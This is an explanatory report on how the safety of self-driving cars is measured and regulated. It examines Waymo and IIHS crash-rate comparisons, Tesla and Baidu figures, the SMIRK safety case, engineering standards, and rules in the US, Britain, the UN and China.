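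Kalra and Paddock expected that even after simulation and track tests, some uncertainty about the cars' safety would remain when the public began using them. They recommended starting with small pilot services, with regulators revising the rules as evidence came in. Waymo's early service in the Phoenix suburbs was one such pilot, and the company's later crash records cover enough miles to test some of the claims in the table.

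## What the crash records show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, with no human driver in the car or driving it remotely. Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that companies must send to the federal government, while the human figure comes from police records, and the two sources differ greatly in what they include.

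### The federal reports

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of driverless cars and cars with driver assistance if the automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash. Each report contains coded facts, such as the severity of the worst injury, and a short narrative written by the company.

At first, companies had to file a federal report on almost any contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes one report of a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers report far less. NHTSA estimates that police never learn of about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. Comparing federal reports per mile with police-reported human crashes per mile would therefore make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

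Since the reporting rules changed in June 2025, companies have usually had to report a crash without injuries only if it caused more than $1,000 of damage. They must still report a less damaging one if no other vehicle was involved or if their own car hit the other vehicle. Waymo (2025) stopped comparing its minor crashes with human drivers' after the change, because no records of human crashes use a damage threshold with these exceptions.

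In 2022 US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company's reports count each of its own cars that crashes, so the rate for crashed vehicles is the fair comparison. Using the rate for crashes would make a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers look about 1.7 times as dangerous.

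### Building a human comparison rate

Waymo's researchers start with state police records for the counties where its cars operate. They count only passenger vehicles that crashed on the types of road Waymo used, leaving out freeways, and divide by the miles people drove there. They then adjust for location, because crashes are more common in dense districts. For example, if drivers crash six times per million miles downtown and twice per million in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown, the city's rate is 2.8 crashes per million miles. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, its cars should be compared with a rate of 4.8.

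For crashes with any injury, the researchers also raise the human rate to account for the 32% that are not reported to police. They make no such adjustment for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

These steps follow the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), a list of good practices for such studies. Staff from Waymo and from IIHS, where Teoh and colleagues work, helped write it. The checklist recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. One self-driving car might go 1 million miles between crashes where people go 750,000, and another might go 500,000 where people go 250,000. Both go 250,000 miles further between crashes than people do, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

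### Waymo's results

Waymo's main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million rider-only miles through January 2025. It found that Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes per mile than human drivers with serious injuries, with any injury and with airbag deployments. The largest reduction was at intersections, where injury crashes with other vehicles were 96% less frequent (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

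Waymo has since applied the same methods to more miles. The newest figures, released in September 2026, run through June. The table gives the number of crashes they imply. Some crashes appear in more than one row.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
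| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The human rate for serious-injury crashes is 0.21 per million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have

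0.21 × 271.3 ≈ 57

of them over Waymo's distance. Waymo's unrounded figures give 58. The city figures imply that two of Waymo's three were in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

The percentage reduction is uncertain because it is based on only three crashes. The 95% confidence interval for the fleet's true average over the same distance is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which puts the reduction between 85% and 99%. The count could also be too low, because Waymo requests the police report only if its own federal report described an injury as serious or fatal. It would miss a crash that the company called moderate and the police called serious. Even if it had missed six such crashes, making nine in all, the reduction would still be 84%.

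Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes compared with human drivers has held steady as its fleet has grown. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reported an 83% reduction over 44 million miles, close to the 82% over 271 million. The total number of crashes has risen with the size of the fleet. Enrico's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) reported that crashes in Los Angeles tripled while the rate per mile fell.

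### An independent check

Waymo's study deserves suspicion because the company was evaluating its own product and its researchers made many choices that could have tilted the result. Teoh and colleagues provide the best check so far, using a different method. They read the narrative of every crash involving a driverless or supervised car from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company's fame. Of 736 crashes on public roads, they judged that only 159 would or might have been reported. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in 50 million driverless miles.

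The self-driving cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

The data did not show that Waymo's cars were safer around cyclists. They had three police-reportable cyclist crashes, a rate 1.19 times the human one, with a margin of error from 0.38 to 3.69. Three crashes are too few to tell whether the cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers. Companies must also report every incident involving a cyclist, however slight, which may raise Waymo's rate relative to the human one. Over more than five times the distance, Waymo reported nine injuries where 65 were expected. This is much stronger evidence that cyclists are safer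 around its cars, though it comes from the company.

The IIHS study is independent in its judgements, but its mileage data come from Waymo. The IIHS and Waymo studies also use different human crash rates for comparison, and the choice makes a large difference in San Francisco. Without the adjustment for unreported injuries, Waymo's estimate of the human injury-crash rate is about 1.3 per million miles in Phoenix and 1.7 in Los Angeles, almost exactly the IIHS figures. In San Francisco, Waymo's estimate is about 4.6 and the IIHS estimate about 1.3.

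The IIHS team used the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo's cars spent those years mostly in the dense city. Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate is therefore probably closer to the truth, but a large part of the company's result depends on that estimate. If the IIHS rate for San Francisco, adjusted for unreported injuries, replaced it, the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 71%, which is still a big improvement on human driving.

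### Objections to the comparison

The human crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, tired or texting. Streetsblog USA (2026), a news site that campaigns for safer streets, called the human standard "way too low". Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. It also compares its cars, in simulation, with a model of an alert driver who is watching the hazard. Even if alert, sober drivers had only half as many serious-injury crashes as the average, they would have had 29, compared with Waymo's three.

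Driverless taxis might also be compared with human ride-hailing drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) made this comparison using data from San Francisco, but Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles to the state regulator by then. Waymo says there is still no public source of crashes and miles for ride-hailing drivers that covers a wide range of crash severity.

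A crash involving an empty car puts fewer people at risk of injury. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reported that nearly half of Waymo's miles in the state are driven without a passenger. In the IIHS sample, 45% of police-reportable crashes with an occupied Waymo involved a known or possible injury, compared with 19% when the Waymo was empty. If crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as those with occupied cars, there would have been about 40% more injury crashes. Applying that increase to Waymo's newest figures would lower the 82% reduction to roughly 75%.

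*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined the same problem across all companies. In its comparison, someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of crashes with human drivers. When the driverless car had people aboard, the share was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen as much as injuries. This is a good answer. Having no one in the car to injure is also a real benefit, unless empty cars add so much traffic that they cause other crashes.

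The comparison covers surface streets in five areas with hardly any snow. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to compare, although a missed obstacle is far more dangerous on a freeway. Its cars also use slower streets than most drivers do. In the IIHS study, 48% of their crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. This probably makes Waymo's crashes milder, and IIHS could not adjust for it. Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, which may bias the comparison against its cars because human crash rates are higher late at night.

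**Deaths.** Waymo publishes no separate rate for fatal crashes, saying that it has too few miles. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. This is twice the rate used in the 275-million-mile calculation because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, including those whose drivers did nothing wrong. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. If Waymo's cars had been in two, luck would remain a possible explanation, because drivers no safer than average would be in two or fewer about 6% of the time.

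In one such case, in Tempe in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit and killed the rider. To study deaths, Waymo relies mostly on simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but it leaves out any new kind of fatal crash that the software might cause.

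### Insurance claims and individual crashes

The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used liability claims instead of police reports, because claims also reflect who was to blame. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when Swiss Re compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than older cars. However, Waymo had only two bodily injury claims, and Waymo employees co-wrote the study. A later Swiss Re study found similar reductions as the service moved into new cities, according to the trade newsletter EVwire.

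In 2025, the newsletter Understanding AI reviewed federal reports on all 45 Waymo crashes in a six-month period that had injured someone or set off an airbag. In three, a passenger leaving the car opened a door into someone on a bicycle or scooter, and in one a front wheel fell off. Of the other 41, 37 seemed mostly or entirely someone else's fault, including 24 in which another vehicle hit a stationary Waymo. Fault was less clear in the remaining four. Three were sideswipes in tight spaces, and in the fourth a Waymo braked hard for a cat and several cars behind it ran into each other.

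Waymo wrote those narratives, so the finding is weaker than it looks. Jang used a language model to decide from company narratives which vehicle had struck the other. The coded damage showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. Jang's method also classed 18% of crashes with a coded airbag deployment as too minor for the police, because their narratives never mentioned the deployment.

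Driverless cars still compare well with human drivers in the coded fields of the crash records. In the more serious rear-end crashes from 2021 to 2024, Jang found about one driverless car that hit the vehicle in front for every eight that were hit from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Abrupt braking could cause cars to be hit from behind more often, which would make them look better on this measure. Jang found no sign of this, since the driverless cars were already stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars.

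### Dusk, darkness and turning

A widely cited study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles under similar conditions. According to Jang's summary, automated vehicles were less likely to crash than human-driven vehicles in most conditions, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning.

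The figure is weak evidence that driverless cars fail at dusk, although low light is a plausible cause of trouble for cameras. The sample mixed driverless cars with driver assistance, and the researchers had no data on how many miles each group drove at each hour. If automated cars do a larger share of their driving at dusk than other vehicles do, a larger share of their crashes will happen then, even if dusk is no harder for them. The IIHS figures have the same limitation. Of Waymo's police-reportable crashes, 41% happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, but a taxi fleet probably does more of its driving at night.

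Jang found the opposite for turning. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a share of driverless crashes less than half as large as their share of human-driven crashes. However, the language model that sorted the crash narratives got the crash type right in only 74% of the cases Jang could check, and the coded fields could not confirm this category. The two studies also cover different vehicles. Waymo's own data support Jang's result for Waymo's cars, which have their largest advantage over human drivers in intersection crashes.

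### Tesla and the Chinese companies

Nobody can calculate a similar rate for Waymo's competitors. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles.

For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, one per 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without it, and one per 702,000 miles for all US driving. The ninefold difference between Autopilot and the US average doesn't measure safety alone, because drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes per mile are much rarer. For example, if people crash 0.5 times per million miles on highways and twice per million elsewhere, and do 30% of their driving on highways, their overall rate is 1.55 crashes per million miles. A system that is no safer than they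 are but does 90% of its driving on highways would have a rate of 0.65, which is 58% lower.

Tesla's figures also measure the car and its driver together. If the cameras miss a stopped lorry and the driver brakes, no crash enters the record. Tesla opened a separate page for Full Self-Driving in November 2025, but in those figures too, the software gets credit for crashes that a supervising driver prevented.

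Tesla's Robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. The crash reports alone are not enough to tell whether the service is safer or more dangerous than Waymo. That comparison also requires the number of miles Tesla's service has driven with such an employee in the car and the number it has driven without one.

Tesla also withholds much of what its reports contain. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. In each, a Model 3 with driver assistance on had stopped in a freeway lane when another vehicle hit it, and its driver died. Tesla redacted the narrative, the software version and the operating area as confidential business information. The public reports therefore don't show whether the software braked for something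 that was not there, whether it stopped because the driver had not responded to its warnings, or whether the cause had nothing to do with perception.

The Chinese company Baidu said in late 2025 that its driverless cars averaged one airbag deployment per 10.1 million kilometres, or about 0.16 per million miles. The rate is about 0.05 per million miles for airbags in Waymo's own cars and 1.06 for those in human-driven cars on comparable US streets. The ranking may mean little, because the streets, traffic and cars differ, and Baidu has not published a list of crashes that others could check. A fair test would need the airbag deployment rate for human drivers in the same Chinese districts.

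### What a crash rate tells us about perception

Crash rates reflect everything that helps a car avoid crashes, not just perception. Waymo's cars have detailed maps, obey speed limits, stay out of places they are not ready for and can get help from a remote assistant in a confusing scene. They also have no driver who might be drunk or asleep, which probably explains much of the 97% fall in single-vehicle injury crashes. With detailed maps and no impaired driver, a fairly ordinary perception system could keep a car from running off the road. Rear-end crash rates can instead make perception look worse than it is, because most of these crashes happen when someone else hits the Waymo, which better perception does little to prevent.

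The pedestrian figures are the most informative, because a car that often failed to detect people could hardly have injured only seven where human drivers would have injured 93. Cautious driving helps here too, though. Braking to a stop takes about a third less distance from 40 km/h than from 50, so a slower car will avoid some people that a faster one with the same detector would hit.

Many perception errors hurt nobody and never enter these figures. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses without a reported collision, and they also drove past signs closing a freeway ramp. The injury rate can stay low even if such mistakes keep happening, as long as there is usually no child in the road or worker behind the cones. The rate also doesn't show how much of the safety is due to neural networks and how much to lidar, maps or careful driving. To find that out, Waymo would have to compare versions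 of its system that differ in only one of these, and it has not published crash rates for any such comparison.

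## What safety standards and laws require beyond crash records

A company launching its first driverless car has no crash record. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation on safety rules, points out that collision figures arrive too late to help officials decide whether to allow a car on the road.

Before launch, evidence that a self-driving car is safe has to come from track tests, simulation, supervised driving and design reviews. Engineers often organise this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument starts with a claim, such as "this car will not hit a pedestrian crossing a dry road in daylight", and breaks it into smaller ones: the camera network finds the pedestrian at 50 metres, the computer responds within a tenth of a second, and the brakes stop the car in the distance left. Each smaller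 claim needs evidence, such as test results or a calculation.

This layout makes the weak points easier to find. A critic can accept the braking calculation and still object that the test images contained no children. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes a newer version of the method in which engineers also record "defeaters", reasons the argument might be wrong.

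### A published safety case for a pedestrian detector

Companies rarely publish their safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car will reach in under four seconds, a small version of the YOLO detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the "safety cage", then checks whether the image resembles the training data. If it doesn't, the car doesn't brake. This check is meant to prevent braking for things that only look like people.

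The team kept the operating conditions as easy as it could. SMIRK works on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line at constant speed. Within those conditions, the team required, for example, that the detector miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and raise at most one false alarm per thousand images within 80 metres.

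The team also wrote requirements for the data. The images had to be taken from the car's own camera position and show pedestrians from every angle, at distances from 10 to 100 metres and speeds from standing still to running, with some partly hidden. Each labelled box had to contain the whole person and be no more than 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. The simulator offered eight human figures. The team used three for training, two for the developers' own tests, and three, including a child and a road worker, for a final test by engineers who had not worked on the network.

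In the final test, which used about 209,000 images, the detector alone raised twice as many false alarms as the limit allowed. The safety cage cut them to about one per 7,000 images, but it also rejected some correct detections of pedestrians. This raised the miss rate within 50 metres from 0.2% to 3.2%, still under the limit for misses.

SMIRK did worse on the road worker than that average suggests. The cage added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were images of this one figure. The worker appears in about a third of the 87,000 pedestrian images at that range, so SMIRK missed roughly 9% of the worker's images, which is over the limit. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the hardest group, but not for the worker. IIHS later found a similar weakness in cars on sale, some of which usually hit a dummy wearing reflective strips.

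The team also judged repeated misses against a looser limit than the requirement sets. The requirement lets SMIRK miss a pedestrian more than once in only 1% of five-image sequences, but the team used a limit of 3%, and SMIRK scored 2.3%. These errors endanger nobody, since SMIRK will never drive a real car, but outside readers can find such errors when the evidence is public.

The team then tested the whole system in 25 simulated scenes with a pedestrian in the car's path. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a person 20 metres away ran towards the car while it was doing 58 km/h, and it hit them at almost full speed. In another 13 scenes, which used simple shapes such as cubes and cones, SMIRK never braked.

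Borg and colleagues acknowledge most of the gaps. The simulated scenes vary so little that the detector had hardly any examples of things that are not pedestrians. Every pedestrian returns the same radar echo. The cage was unreliable for objects closer than 10 metres, so the team switched it off there. Even for this almost empty road, the safety case required 34 separate pieces of evidence. A safety case for a city taxi would also have to cover night, rain, crowds and other traffic.

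### What the standards cover

The four engineering standards that matter most for perception are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and none specifies how many pedestrians a detector may miss.

**ISO 26262** covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, both random hardware failures and design mistakes. For perception, it requires engineers to plan for faults such as a camera that freezes on an old image or a memory error that corrupts a network's weights. Engineers rate each hazard partly by whether the driver could control it. SMIRK's team judged a missed pedestrian highly controllable, because the driver can still brake, and false braking almost uncontrollable. A driverless car has no driver to brake for a missed pedestrian, so that rating would have to change.

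**ISO 21448** covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. Low sun may wash out an image, or a detector may never have learned to recognise a lorry from the side. In the Tesla crash at Williston, for example, the braking system worked as designed. Engineers list the conditions known to cause trouble, test the system in them, and keep looking for others until they judge the remaining risk small enough. Each company decides how to show that it has looked hard enough. The standard excludes deliberate attacks, such as stickers on a stop sign.

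**ISO/PAS 8800**, published in 2024, adapts both of these to machine learning. Engineers learn little from inspecting a network's code, because its behaviour comes mostly from its training data. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* explains that the guidance therefore concentrates on data and tools. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) states that engineers should base a network's safety requirements on, among other things, a definition of the inputs it may receive and the weaknesses found while it is in use. But the guidance assumes that the acceptable risk for the whole car has already been converted into an error rate for the network. This conversion is the hardest step, because a miss rate does not translate into a crash rate.

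**UL 4600**, first published in 2020, covers the safety case for the whole vehicle. It lists many topics the case must address, from sensor failures to pedestrian behavior, and calls for assessors independent of the development team. It doesn't prescribe a design or set a pass mark, so a company could meet it with cameras alone if its safety case justified that choice.

### How Waymo decides that a system is ready

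Waymo decides for itself whether its cars are ready to launch. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a review of the results from all of the company's safety work, including hazard analysis, hardware tests, simulated crashes and supervised driving. Senior staff then judge whether the cars can operate in a particular place and set of conditions without unreasonable risk. After launch, Waymo checks whether the cars perform as well as it expected from the figures used to approve them.

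Waymo's process combines measurements with judgement, which is sensible when no single measurement is enough. But "unreasonable risk" has no numerical definition, and Waymo has not published a full safety case for any release, so outsiders cannot check one as they can SMIRK's. The crash record suggests that the process has worked well overall, but the process did not stop the update that made cars pass stopped school buses.

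### What the law requires

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no standard yet tests how well an automated system drives. NHTSA's main powers are to investigate defects, press for recalls and demand crash reports once cars are on the road. The lawyer Kara Fischer (2026) writes in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that the federal strategy of 3 September 2026 keeps these powers but creates no new duties. The main federal approval a company may need before launch is an exemption for a car that doesn't meet an existing standard, for instance because it has no steering wheel. In 2026 NHTSA granted the first such exemption for commercial robotaxis. Waymo's converted cars, which kept their steering wheels, didn't need an exemption.

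The Transportation Department has promised "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency", but NHTSA is still preparing the notice that would ask for comments on them, so binding tests are probably years away. The nearest thing to a federal perception test is the emergency braking rule, whose deadline NHTSA wants to move to 2031. Congress has not set such standards either. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026), the House left a national framework, the SELF DRIVE Act, out of its transport bill, although the bill would require makers of driverless trucks to produce a safety case.

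In practice, regulators often rely on pressure. In July 2026, NHTSA told developers to stop their cars obstructing police, fire engines and ambulances. It warned that a car that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public" (Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*).

States control licensing and traffic law. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial use. A company also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Applicants must describe the conditions in which the car will operate and certify that they have tested it in those conditions. State officials review the application but do not test the car's perception themselves. Their strongest tool is to suspend a permit, as they did with Cruise.

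Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Transport Secretary must decide whether a car can drive itself "safely and legally" before people may use it without watching the road. Authorised cars must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver meets. The government published ten draft principles for judging this in June 2026, and the consultation closed on 9 September (*Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026)). Under those that bear directly on perception, a car should detect hazards, adapt to the weather, respond to emergency services and avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any one group of road users.

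The government rejected a numerical target because British trials are too small to show whether a car meets one. Assessors would instead judge how a car behaves, somewhat as driving examiners do. The government argues that if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver, a fleet of them will be as safe as such drivers. This is the weakest step in its reasoning. An examiner can infer a lot from watching a person for an hour because people who handle ordinary traffic well can usually also recognise a chain across a driveway or a person in a wheelchair. A neural network may handle ordinary traffic perfectly and fail to recognise either. The draft does address one common flaw in crash comparisons by specifying that any human drivers used for comparison should be unimpaired, attentive and from similar places.

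**The United Nations and the European Union.** On 24 June 2026 a UN vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). China, the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan drafted the rules together (Xinhua, *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems*, 2026). One version is a UN regulation that lets countries that approve cars before sale, including EU members, Britain and Japan, recognise each other's approvals. The other is a technical regulation that countries such as the United States and China can write into their own law.

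The UN rules again set the required safety level at that of a competent and careful driver. They require a manufacturer to have an audited safety management system, a safety case, several kinds of testing, and monitoring after launch. Approval authorities therefore examine how the company works as well as how the car drives, which suits software that keeps changing.

The EU has had its own approval rules for driverless vehicles since 2022, which originally covered up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. The rules include a non-binding guideline of at most one death per 10 million hours of driving. To show this by driving alone, a fleet would need about 30 million hours without a death, or about 900 million miles at 30 mph, so before launch a manufacturer can only argue that its vehicles meet the guideline.

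**China.** In August 2026 China announced its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 cars, whose drivers must take over when asked, and Level 4 cars. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) reports that the automated system must be as safe as a "qualified and attentive" human driver. A Level 3 car must monitor whether its driver can take over, and bring itself to the safest possible state if the driver does not respond. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026) reports that the standard also includes fixed test scenarios. These make results comparable, but manufacturers can tune their systems to them, so the results are poor evidence of how well a car handles rare objects.

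| Place | What a company must show before launch | Who checks it before launch | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, federal | That the vehicle meets ordinary standards, by its own certification | Nobody, unless it needs an exemption | Crash reports, partly redacted, and recalls |
| California | Operating conditions and a certificate of testing | State officials, mainly on paper | Collision reports |
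| Britain (draft rules) | That the car drives safely and legally by itself | An approval authority and the Transport Secretary | A yearly government report on how the cars perform |
| UN regulation, including the EU | A safety case, test results and an audited management system | An approval authority | The rules, but not normally the company's safety case |
| China, from July 2027 | That the model meets the mandatory standard | Government regulators | Lists of approved models |

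### Whether to launch early or wait for independent review

In the United States, safety groups generally want more testing and stricter evaluation before deployment, while the industry presents automated cars as a way to make roads safer soon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting of UL 4600, has long argued that companies should follow the industry's own safety standards and have independent assessors check that they do. He also objects to judging a car only by its average safety, since a fleet can have fewer crashes than human drivers and still put some groups at greater risk or break rules that any competent driver would follow.

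The best-known case for launching early is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. The study compared allowing driverless cars on US roads once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not save lives in the long run under any of the conditions modelled, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths over several decades. Early cars save a few lives immediately, but more importantly, their experience on the road helps later cars improve sooner.

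Kalra and Groves's study assumes that regulators know when a car is 10% safer. Crash records can't show this in time, because by the formula used earlier, demonstrating a 10% cut in deaths would take about 51 billion miles. Someone has to judge from other evidence, and a company that has spent billions on its car is badly placed to judge alone. The study therefore offers a strong argument against demanding near-perfection, but a much weaker one against having outsiders check the safety case.

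The harm from delaying driverless cars for a review depends on the size of the fleet. If a review held up a new service for six months, in which the cars would have driven 50 million miles, even a perfect car would have saved less than one life, because human drivers average about half a death over that distance. If driverless cars with half the human death rate did a tenth of all US driving, a six-month halt would lead to nearly 900 more deaths, but by then the cars would have a long crash record. An early delay could still lead to many deaths if it pushed back all later deployment. That effect would be smaller if companies could learn nearly as much from supervised driving, which could continue during a review.

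It is also unclear how much reviewers would catch. A competent outsider reading Uber's design documents could have spotted the mistaken assumption about where pedestrians cross, but Waymo's own engineers missed the school bus fault. Outside review of every update would be slow and would probably still miss faults like that one. Independent review is most justified at the first launch and at major changes, such as removing the safety driver, adding freeways or dropping a type of sensor, with close monitoring in between. The new UN rules come closer to this approach than US federal law does.
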